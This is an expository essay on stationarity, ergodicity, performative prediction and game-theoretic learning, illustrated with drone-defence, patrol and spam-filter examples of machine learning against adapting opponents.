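# Ergodicity, stationarity and machine learning against adapting opponents in war and security

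## What stationarity and ergodicity mean, and where learning relies on them

Stationarity and ergodicity are properties of random processes, which are sequences that involve chance, such as coin tosses, daily temperatures, traffic on a computer network or attacks along a stretch of front. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. It is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Ergodic theory grew out of nineteenth-century physics. Ludwig Boltzmann and others wanted to replace the long-run average for one container of gas with an average over all the states the gas might be in, and had to ask when this was valid.

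Stationarity and ergodicity matter to machine learning because a learning system gets its rules from past records. A filter that sorts malicious files from harmless ones, a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage and a model that forecasts where fighting will break out all find regularities in old cases and apply them to new ones. This works to the extent that the new cases resemble the old. In war and security, an opponent gains by making new cases differ from old ones, which threatens stationarity. Some losses, such as a sunk ship or a dead crew, also cannot be undone however well things go afterwards, which threatens ergodicity. People often treat the two problems as one, though their remedies are quite different.

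### Two averages and a bag of coins

A process that produces successive observations X₁, X₂, X₃, … is stationary if, for every k and h, the block X₁ to Xₖ has the same joint probability distribution as the block h steps later, Xₕ₊₁ to Xₕ₊ₖ. Informally, someone given an undated stretch of the record cannot tell from its statistics whether it comes from early or late. The values may still fluctuate, and each may depend on the one before.

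Ergodicity compares two ways of averaging. The time average follows a single history and takes (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n as n grows. The ensemble average is taken over many parallel histories at one moment t, which gives the expected value E[Xₜ]. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a process as ergodic if the two averages are equal at every moment and along every history, except for a set of histories with total probability zero.

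A process can have one property without the other. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before anyone looks, the chance of heads is 50% on the first toss and on the thousandth. The probability of any pattern of tosses is also the same wherever in the sequence it starts, so the process is stationary. It is not ergodic, because the long-run frequency of heads in a single history is 90% or 10%, depending on the coin drawn, while the ensemble average is 50%.

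This hardly hurts a learner that can watch for a while. A head is nine times as likely with the heads-heavy coin as with the other, and a tail is nine times as likely with the other coin, so eight heads and two tails put the odds at 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favour of the heads-heavy coin. From then on the learner predicts as well as anyone could, without needing the 50% average over both coins.

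The example generalises. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, start from John von Neumann's theorem that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. Chance first picks a component, which then produces the whole history, so one record carries information about that component only. They argue that a learner should care about this component, since future cases will come from it too, and they prove that a mixture then takes no more data to learn than its components do. If the learner instead has to estimate averages over all the components, including those it will never observe, a single record may be useless however long it runs. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that the best predictor for such a mixture is itself random, because it depends on which component chance picks.

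Problems arise when someone has to act before seeing enough tosses to identify the coin, or pools records from many different bags. Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that may end up in either a small town or a big city, each with different dangers. A policy tuned to the average of the two can be wrong for both. Similarly, a forecast based on the pooled records of many wars can be wrong for the one war that a general staff is fighting.

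### A process that starts out of balance

A process can also be ergodic without being stationary. Suppose a radar set that works today has a 10% chance of breaking down by tomorrow, and a repair crew has a 30% chance each day of fixing a broken one. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. If the set is new and working on day 0, the chance that it works on day t is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ, which gives 90% on day 1, 84% on day 2, about 80% on day 3, and very nearly 75% from the second week on. These probabilities change from day to day, so the process is not stationary, but in every long history the set works about 75% of the time.

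Strictly, the chain is also not ergodic, because the ensemble average on day 1 is 90%, not 75%. Baumann and colleagues therefore use a looser condition, asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the time and ensemble averages to agree only in the long run. They show that a finite chain meets this condition if it ends up in the same set of recurring states from any starting point and does not move through them in a fixed cycle. The effect of the starting state then shrinks geometrically, like the 0.6ᵗ above.

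So learning can still work when the data change. Extrapolating from the radar's first week, a planner would expect it to work about 80% of the time, which is somewhat too high. If the planner kept recording, the average would reach the right figure without any special technique, because the early days would count for less and less.

### Losses that multiply

The bag of coins is non-ergodic because something is hidden, but a process can also be non-ergodic when nothing is hidden. The standard example is a gamble from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). Baumann and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A gambler starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it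 by 40%.

The average of the factors 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round, to 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n rounds. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting 100. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one head together with one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 13,000 and median wealth is about 0.5. Roughly one gambler in seven is ahead at that point, and about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000 tosses. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the high average to a few gamblers who grow exponentially rich while everybody else's wealth falls close to zero.

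The expected gain differs from what a single gambler experiences over time because gains and losses multiply. If the gambler won 50 cents or lost 40 cents on every toss, regardless of current wealth, the gains and losses would add up, and over time the gambler would make the expected 5 cents a toss, borrowing if necessary. When gains and losses multiply, the changes in the logarithm of wealth add up. The average change per toss is half of ln 1.5 plus half of ln 0.6, about −0.053, which is the growth rate a single gambler experiences over time. Peters and Gell-Mann call such a quantity an ergodic observable, meaning one that can be computed from a non-ergodic process but whose expected value matches its average over time.

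A learning algorithm can run into this problem. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to choose what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss, with the gain in wealth as the reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. The median run started at 100 and finished at 0.00025. When they trained the same algorithm again with the gain in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, the median run finished at 5,645. The best constant stake under the logarithmic reward is 25% of wealth, which makes wealth grow by about 0.6% a round in nearly every history.

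There is a detail in that experiment that I̶t̶

 is easy to miss. When the researchers ran the first policy a million times instead of a hundred, its mean result came to about 48,000, higher than the mean of the careful policy. The algorithm had done its job, which was to maximise an expected value. The fault lay with the people who chose the objective, and they could repair it by choosing another. This is harder when nobody knows how gains and losses combine. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, estimate the long-run growth rate from the rewards as they come in and add it to the usual objective, though so far only in fairly simple simulated tasks.

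Peters and Gell-Mann grant that expected values can still matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources. In this gamble, the group need not be large. If two gamblers toss separately and split the proceeds after every round, their wealth shrinks by about 0.2% a round, but with three gamblers it grows by about 1.6%. An army with thousands of cheap drones and a common supply of replacements can reasonably care about the average drone, but a navy with one aircraft carrier cannot average its losses across carriers.

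Peters has drawn much larger conclusions about economics from this, and economists have objected. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied that his work rests on elementary misunderstandings, according to Erasmus School of Economics' *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*. The dispute does not affect the arithmetic. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) points out that an agent who maximises long-run growth when gains multiply behaves just like the textbook risk-averse agent with logarithmic utility, so the two schools can give the same advice on this gamble.

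### Losses that end the sequence

Destruction, the extreme case, is an absorbing state, which a process never leaves once it has entered. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for every time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd of people, who destroy the robot on an average of one trip in 100. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has an expected yield of 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, against 80 for the safe one. But the chance of surviving 100 trips through the crowd is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a robot that keeps taking that route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

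Expected value is less of a problem here than in the coin toss. A designer who sums expected reward over a long enough future will correctly choose the safe route. The direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, however long the robot keeps trying, while the safe route earns 80 points a trip without limit and is ahead from the 23rd trip on. The mistake comes from scoring each trip separately or from discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. If each trip counts for less than about 92% of the one before, the direct route through the crowd again scores higher. Baumann and colleagues leave the general relation between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

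Absorbing states are usually hard to notice in reinforcement learning because the experimenter restarts the simulation after each episode. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) removes these restarts. If εₜ is the chance of falling into an absorbing state at step t, the chance of surviving n steps is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). This product goes to zero as n grows if the risk never drops below some fixed positive level. It can stay above zero if the agent learns fast enough. For example, a risk that starts at 1% and halves at every step gives the agent about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

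In the main manipulation task, a simulated robot arm pushed objects around a table, and the researchers moved the goals progressively closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with resets. To check whether the task was just getting harder, the researchers put a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended in an irrecoverable state. In a simpler navigation task, one planning method eventually learned to cross a trap at speed without getting caught, but it fell in repeatedly while learning. All of these results come from simulation, where falling in only uses up computer time.

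### What the two kinds of learning assume

Supervised learning fits a function f that maps an input X, say an aerial image, to a label Y, say "tank" or "tractor". What the user cares about is the true risk, the expected loss E[L(f(X), Y)] over the cases the system will meet, where L is a penalty for wrong answers. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution of those cases. So training minimises the empirical risk instead, the average loss over n labelled examples:

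(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this substitution works only if the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use. Then, with enough examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk. When the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, a low error on the old data is no longer good evidence of a low error on the new data.

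The effect of a shift depends on which part of the distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions cameras that start to produce blurred images, and sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate. In a concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. If an army starts to hide rocket launchers in ordinary lorries, the lorries look the same in pictures but the label "harmless" is now wrong, so more pictures from before the change will not help.

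The usual textbook condition also requires the examples to be independent of one another, which is stronger than necessary. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) cites a result by Adams and Nobel that, for model classes of limited complexity, minimising the empirical risk still works in the limit when the examples are dependent, provided that the process is stationary and ergodic. As the bag of coins showed, a learner that stays with one history can often do without ergodicity too. Supervised learning relies mainly on stationarity, or at least on a process that settles down.

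Reinforcement learning relies on more assumptions. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. The usual theory assumes that these transition probabilities are fixed. Its goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards averaged over all the histories the agent might have had, with the consequences seen in the coin toss. The theory also needs some guarantee that mistakes are reversible. Baumann and colleagues use a fairly weak form of this condition, which requires that the agent can get from any state back to the states where the best policy operates.

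Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) find in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes reversibility, explicitly or implicitly. One form of the assumption is periodic resets. Another is to judge the agent only on how well it does from the position its earlier errors have led to, so that an agent in a hopeless position counts as a success because no action could improve matters. They also show why theorists make such assumptions. If an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, it cannot tell them apart without further information. It also cannot undo its choice after trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

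Their solution is to give the agent a mentor it can ask in unfamiliar situations. They prove that if lessons from one state carry over to similar states, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it has to ask. This guarantee holds even in a world without resets, but it depends on a mentor who knows the right action. Such a mentor is hard to find when the weapon or tactic is new to everybody.

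### Four troubles that look alike

A network of microphones that recognises attack drones by their sound can fail in several ways that look much the same in a report of missed drones.

If the season changes, wind and bare trees alter the background noise, and a model trained in July does badly in December. This is plain non-stationarity, and it happens regardless of how good the microphones are. Training on new recordings, or on a stock of recordings from every season, fixes the problem.

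The network may also have too little data. Rare events need long records even when nothing changes. A robot that faces a 1% risk per trip has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trips unharmed, so 300 quiet trips are only just enough to cast serious doubt on a risk of that size. Dependence between observations makes the problem worse. Shalizi and Kontorovich note that ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly, so even in a stationary, ergodic world the record may be too short.

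Non-ergodicity, by contrast, remains even with a perfect model. Suppose the operators know exactly how often a drone gets through, and one that gets through destroys the command post. Knowing the average rate does not protect them from that loss. A second command post, smaller stakes, or a different objective for the system that allocates the defences would help. Some critics hold that the non-ergodicity of war rules out machine intelligence altogether, but unequal averages alone do not establish that, since a learner easily handles the bag of coins, where the averages are also unequal.

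Finally, the drone crews may fit quieter propellers because the microphones work. The data then change in response to the model, which is known as endogenous non-stationarity. Baumann and colleagues remark that an environment full of other learners looks non-stationary to a single agent even if its underlying rules are fixed. Retraining on fresh recordings helps only until the crews respond to the new model. The old recordings may contain no sign that this will happen. The attackers had no reason to change their routine while the defenders kept to theirs, so the data could look stationary until the new system went into service.

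## How data change when opponents respond to a model

Economists studied responses like that of the drone crews decades before computer scientists did, because people also adapt to forecasts, taxes and interest rates.

The best-known statement of the problem is the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models, fitted to past economic data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in those data depended on what people had expected of the old policy. In many past years, for example, unemployment had been low when inflation was high. But if a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, firms and workers come to expect this and build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. A model can therefore forecast well while policy stays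 the same and still wrongly predict the effects of a change.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies Goodhart's law to machine learning. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to count the books. But parents who know about the count can buy books that nobody will read, which makes the count a much weaker sign of how well the pupil will do.

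Neither argument shows that a public forecast must be wrong. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, made that claim about economic forecasts in 1928, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can be right if the outcome depends continuously on it. Suppose the quantity being forecast lies between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, and if it is 1, the outcome cannot be higher. Because the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast, and a forecaster who finds that number can publish it and be right.

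### A classifier that moves first

Hardt and colleagues turn the bookshelf example into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each input. Contestant studies the classifier and may change the input, at a cost, before submitting it. Jury wants the classifier's verdict on the changed input to match the true label of the original. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, and so gains from a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

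Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books. Each extra book costs a family 0.1, and a family will buy up to 19 books to get a child in. If the school accepts everyone with more than 50 books, families who start with as few as 32 will buy enough to get in. If it requires at least 70, a family with 51 books will still buy the 19 it lacks, but a family with 50 won't buy 20. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with 51 to 69 books, who already met its original criterion, have to buy books just to get in.

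Hardt and colleagues prove that a bar of this kind comes close to the best possible result if costs are separable. This means that each state has a number, and moving to another state costs the difference between the two numbers, or nothing if the new state's number is lower. For general costs, they show that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction.

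They also tried the approach on records of review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to their malware defeats the purpose of sending it. A classifier that accounted for how hard each feature was for spammers to change was more accurate than a standard one, even when the estimates of that difficulty were off and there was only a little gaming. The researchers assumed the amount of gaming and varied it. Still, it is sensible for a defender to rely on features that the opponent finds hard to change.

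### Retraining against a response

A school has to know what books cost if it wants to raise its threshold in advance. Most organisations instead wait until a model's performance drops, then retrain it on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field of the same name, analysed this habit. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

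In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model. D(θ) is the distribution of the data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. If θ describes a drone detector, D(θ) describes the flights that attackers make when they face that detector. The measure of a model is then its performative risk:

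PR(θ) = E[L(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

This is the expected loss over the data that the model brings about. It is hard to minimise because θ appears twice, so a change in θ that reduces the loss on current data also changes future data. Retraining does not account for this effect. At each step, it chooses as θₜ₊₁ the parameters with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ). A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged.

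For example, suppose a model forecasts how many more attack drones than usual will come to a sector each night, with negative numbers for fewer than usual. If the defenders prepare for a usual night, 10 more than usual come. For every additional drone in the forecast, the defenders bring up guns, and the attackers send half a drone fewer. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the new forecast to the latest average:

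θ(next) = 10 + εθ, with ε = −0.5

Starting from θ = 0, the forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and then settle near 6.67. Each retraining halves the distance to that number. When the forecast is 6.67, the attackers send 10 − 0.5 × 6.67 = 6.67 more drones than usual, so the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it.

Now suppose the attackers hold back 1.2 drones for each one in the forecast, so that ε = −1.2. The forecasts run 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88, swinging more widely with each retraining. A stable forecast still exists, at about 4.55, and defenders who started there would stay there. From any other starting point, each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from 4.55 by 1.2. In practice the swings would stop growing when the attackers ran out of drones, but the forecasts would still alternate between far too high and far too low.

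To generalise this, Perdomo and colleagues need a measure of how strongly the data respond. They call the map D ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other. In this definition, ε limits the size of the response and is never negative, so the two groups of attackers have sensitivities of 0.5 and 1.2.

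Convergence also depends on two properties of the loss. Its strong convexity, γ, is its smallest upward curvature around its minimum. A large γ keeps the best parameters from moving far when the data change a little. Its smoothness, β, limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. The theorem is that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by εβ/γ or less. In the drone example γ equals β, so the limit on ε is 1, which lies between 0.5 and 1.2 as it should. The limit is never above 1, because γ can't exceed β. If the loss curves five times as sharply in one direction as in another, ε has to stay below 0.2.

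Perdomo and colleagues also show that each of these conditions is needed to guarantee that retraining settles. They construct cases at or above the limit in which it never does. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weak the response is.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the proven version for finite data requires a number of fresh examples per round that grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers also tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulator in which loan applicants adjusted their records to suit the bank's model. The original records were real, but the researchers had programmed how applicants adjusted them.

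### When the response is strong or sudden

Retraining can still converge when opponents respond strongly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that, as in the drone example, are the sum of a part independent of the model and a multiple of the model's prediction. It proposes regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. A penalty of strength δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, and retraining then converges if the size of the response is below 1 + δ. With ε = −1.2 and δ = 1, the forecasts run 5, 2, 3.8, 2.72 and settle at about 3.13. This is too low, since 6.25 more drones than usual arrive, but the defenders can correct it by multiplying the forecast by 1 + δ.

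Hardt also shows that two retrainings are enough to identify the response. In the sequence 0, 10, −2, the first change is 10 and the second is −12, a ratio of −1.2. The defenders can use this ratio to calculate the stable forecast of 4.55 and adopt it immediately. The calculation depends on the attackers following the same rule both times.

When opponents respond suddenly to a forecast, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose raiders can reach a depot by a north road or a south road, and a model gives the probability θ that they will take the south road. If the raiders go north whenever θ is at least ½ and south otherwise, retraining produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Perdomo and colleagues give this example in abstract form. The 1954 argument does not apply because the actual probability that the raiders go south jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = ½ and never equals the forecast.

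Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the defender choose at random among several models. The models come from a low-regret algorithm, which on average does almost as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of these models is performatively stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data these models brought about. The theorem holds for any distribution map, however strong or sudden the response, and they extend it to responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

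On the two roads, retraining on all the data so far has low regret, but retraining on only the latest data does not. With all the data, the forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approach ½, while the raiders end up alternating between the roads. Finding a single stable model is much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues that, for responses above the limit, this is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known fast general method.

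### Why a stable model can perform badly

In the two-road example, the stable mixture gives each road a probability of one half. No fixed forecast would have done better on the raids that took place, but the depot's commander still does not know which road to guard.

A stable model can also be worse than an available alternative, because stability means only that no other model does better on the data that the deployed one produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Opponents might respond quite differently to another model, but the data don't show how. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, every stable model is close to the best one when the response is weak. Their bound on the distance between the two grows in proportion to ε, the strength of the response.

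Conversely, the best model may not be stable. Suppose a spam filter can rely either on wording or on links to malware. A filter that relies on wording catches 95% of spam at first, but only 50% once spammers rewrite their messages. A filter that relies on links catches 85%, and continues to do so because spammers need the links. The link filter is therefore the better choice. But once it is in place, spammers have no reason to disguise their wording, so a wording filter tested on the new data would catch 95%. A team that switches back because of that result will soon catch only 50% again.

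Even a stable and perfectly accurate model can do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. Doctors who see a high estimate may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the estimate. The drone forecast has a milder form of this problem. With ε = −0.5, the stable forecast is exactly right, and 6.67 more drones than usual arrive every night. If the defenders prepared for 20 more, none of the extra drones would come. That forecast would be badly wrong and the sector would be quieter, though the defenders would have to pay for more guns. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call using a model to predict accurately "learning" and using it to change the outcome "steering". An army usually cares more about steering, but a loss function that counts only prediction errors does not directly reward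 it.

### Exploiting a pattern harder

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, extend the idea from single predictions to systems that act over time. They are mainly concerned with cooperation between AI systems and the people and institutions around them, but their definitions fit opponents just as well. A learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity, in their definition, if deploying a policy π changes the transition probabilities P or the rewards R because other agents adapt to it. They then define the train-test-deploy gap as

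Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J_train is the policy's expected return under the historical P, and J_deploy its expected return under the P that its deployment brings about. Testing on data held back from training does not reveal this gap, because those data also date from before deployment.

They add a stronger claim, which they call the self-undermining property. The more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other agents adapt and make those patterns obsolete.

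Suppose that drones can come through a north or a south valley, that all past drones came through the north, and that the chance of shooting a drone down equals the share of the guns in its valley. If the defenders put a share x of their guns in the north, their score on past data, meaning the share of drones shot down, is x. Training to maximise that score would move every gun north. If the attackers respond by sending a share x of their drones through the south, the defenders actually shoot down a share 2x(1 − x). Moving guns north improves both scores up to an even split, but beyond that the score on past data keeps rising while the actual score falls. The defenders expect to shoot down 75% of drones at x = 0.75 but shoot down 37.5%, and at x = 1 they expect 100% but shoot down none.

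The paper formalizes this effect by defining a policy as self-undermining wherever a step that improves J_train reduces J_deploy. According to a proof sketch, this happens if the other agents respond smoothly and their responses hurt the system enough to outweigh the direct benefit of the step. These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. The definition also includes no measure of time, and in the two valleys the attackers respond equally quickly at every x.

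The claim that harder exploitation brings quicker adaptation therefore needs separate support. It is plausible, since heavier losses give an opponent more reason to hurry. But the opponent also has to understand why it is losing and have the parts and engineers to build a countermeasure, and a sufficiently effective weapon might decide a battle before the countermeasure is ready. Trivedi and colleagues do not measure this relationship. Some of their cases resemble an armed contest, such as the decades-long struggle between search engines and the people who manipulate search rankings. In others, the data change even though nobody is trying to defeat the tool, as when drivers lose their sense of direction through satellite navigation or writers stop watching their spelling.

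Trivedi and colleagues argue that these adaptations are hard to predict, because past data contain no example of how others behave once the new system is in use, and because opponents who expect to be predicted will account for that. The designer then has to model the opponent's model of the designer's model, and so on. Wherever the designer stops, they are again treating the opponent as fixed. This is a good argument against perfect prediction but a weaker one against useful prediction, since the school in the bookshelf game anticipated the families' response well enough by knowing the price of a book.

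### An enemy who waits, deceives or invents

Most of these results come from work on loan applicants, spammers and website users. Whether they carry over to war depends largely on the distribution map, which links each deployed model to the distribution of data that follows. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model, deployed at two times, produces the same distribution. According to Podimata's (2025) survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, researchers usually assume that the people a model classifies know its rule and choose their best response to it, and that the designer knows what those people gain from a favourable verdict and how much money or effort it takes them to change. An enemy can break each of these assumptions.

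An army may discover a countermeasure and save it for later. If attackers learn in March how to evade a detector but don't use the method until an offensive in June, the data from April and May look the same as before, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. The model also passes the stability check that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, which is to fit a new model to current data and see whether it does better. Nothing in the records distinguishes this detector from a sound one until the attackers use the method.

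Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns the average loss over many rounds, so it gives little protection against a single disastrous day. One such day in a thousand can raise the average by no more than a thousandth of the worst possible loss. Yet if the defenders lose their only headquarters that day, they have entered a state they cannot leave (an absorbing state).

An enemy who knows that the defenders retrain their model can use the retraining to deceive them. Contestant, in the game of Hardt and colleagues, only wants a favourable verdict this time, but an enemy can accept losses for a month. It can send noisy drones through the north valley every night until the retrained model leads the defenders to move their guns there, and then attack through the south. Defenders who use Hardt's method of identifying the response from two retrainings are just as easy to fool. The attackers can send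 half a drone fewer for each one forecast until the defenders have worked out that ε is −0.5, and then respond differently.

New weapons cause a different kind of failure because they add new kinds of input. Hardt allows deployment to change by any amount how often each kind of input occurs, but requires the same kinds to be possible before and after. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link, so a detector of radio control signals has nothing to detect, and retraining it on more radio signals does not help. Inventions also change costs. For example, if books became free, the school's bar of 70 would not stop anyone.

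Theorists have partly relaxed the assumption that the response rule is fixed. Hardt lets both the independent part of the outcome and the response to the model vary over time. If the response always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, two groups of defenders who start with different models and face the same conditions end up with the same forecasts. But those forecasts may never settle, and two retrainings are no longer enough to identify the response. Farina and Perdomo's extension allows the response to depend on everything the defenders have deployed before, so it covers an enemy who learns. It guarantees only that the defenders do nearly as well as the best fixed model, which is little help if no fixed model could have coped with the enemy's changes.

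Still, an enemy's freedom to respond has limits. A drone has to push air downwards to stay up, which makes some noise whatever the crew does. Hardt's results build on this kind of signal, which does not depend on the model. Quieter propellers cost money and take time to fit. The attackers also cannot read the defenders' model. Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions, but a crew that knows only that its drone did not come back will infer it slowly. If changes are expensive and information is poor, ε may be small enough for retraining to keep up. Both ε and the enemy's response time relative to retraining time depend on the particular war and have to be measured.

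## What can be guaranteed against an adapting opponent

Defenders who cannot measure how an enemy will respond can still put a limit on their losses. The limits come from game theory and from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and sees the result each time. They hold for any sequence of enemy actions, so they do not require stationarity, but they depend on other conditions that often fail in war.

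### A patrol that chooses at random

Suppose an army has two depots, A with supplies worth 3 and B with supplies worth 1. Each night its only patrol guards one depot and the enemy strikes one. The strike destroys the supplies at that depot unless the patrol is there, and the army replaces any losses the next day.

If all past strikes were on A, a system trained on the record will send the patrol to A every night. It loses nothing until the enemy switches to B, and then it loses 1 every night.

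Now suppose that each night, independently of the others, the patrol goes to A with a probability of 75%. A strike on A then succeeds a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A strike on B succeeds three quarters of the time, for an average loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The expected loss is therefore 0.75 a night, whichever target the enemy chooses and however often it switches. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

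No other patrol strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss, because the enemy can gain 0.75 on average, wherever the patrol goes, by striking A on a random 25% of nights and B on the rest. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that when two sides each have finitely many actions and one side's loss is the other's gain, the smallest average loss one side can guarantee always equals the largest average gain the other can guarantee. When both sides play their minimax strategies, neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

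The limit of 0.75 depends only on the army's own losses, so it holds even if the enemy knows the figure of 75% or values the depots differently from the army. But it does not hold if the enemy learns where the patrol is each night. If scouts see the patrol leave, the enemy strikes the other depot, and the average loss rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. In that case the army would do better to guard A every night and lose 1. An enemy who can predict the patrol has the same advantage as one who can see it, so an army that follows a fixed rule, however elaborate, loses at least 1 a night to an enemy who has worked it out.

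A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the minimax value an opponent can gain by best responding to it. Always guarding A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Splitting evenly between the depots has an exploitability of 0.75, because a strike on A then causes a loss of 1.5. Always guarding B has an exploitability of 2.25.

The minimax strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it does not take advantage of an enemy's mistakes. If the enemy strikes A every night out of habit, the minimax patrol keeps losing 0.75 a night, while a patrol that stayed at A would lose nothing. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, make the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where playing each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any strategy.

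### Learning with no assumption about the enemy

A learner can get close to the minimax guarantee and still profit from an enemy's habits. The usual measure of its success is regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single fixed action chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, with N actions available, the regret is

R = (the learner's total loss) − (the smallest total loss of any one of the N actions)

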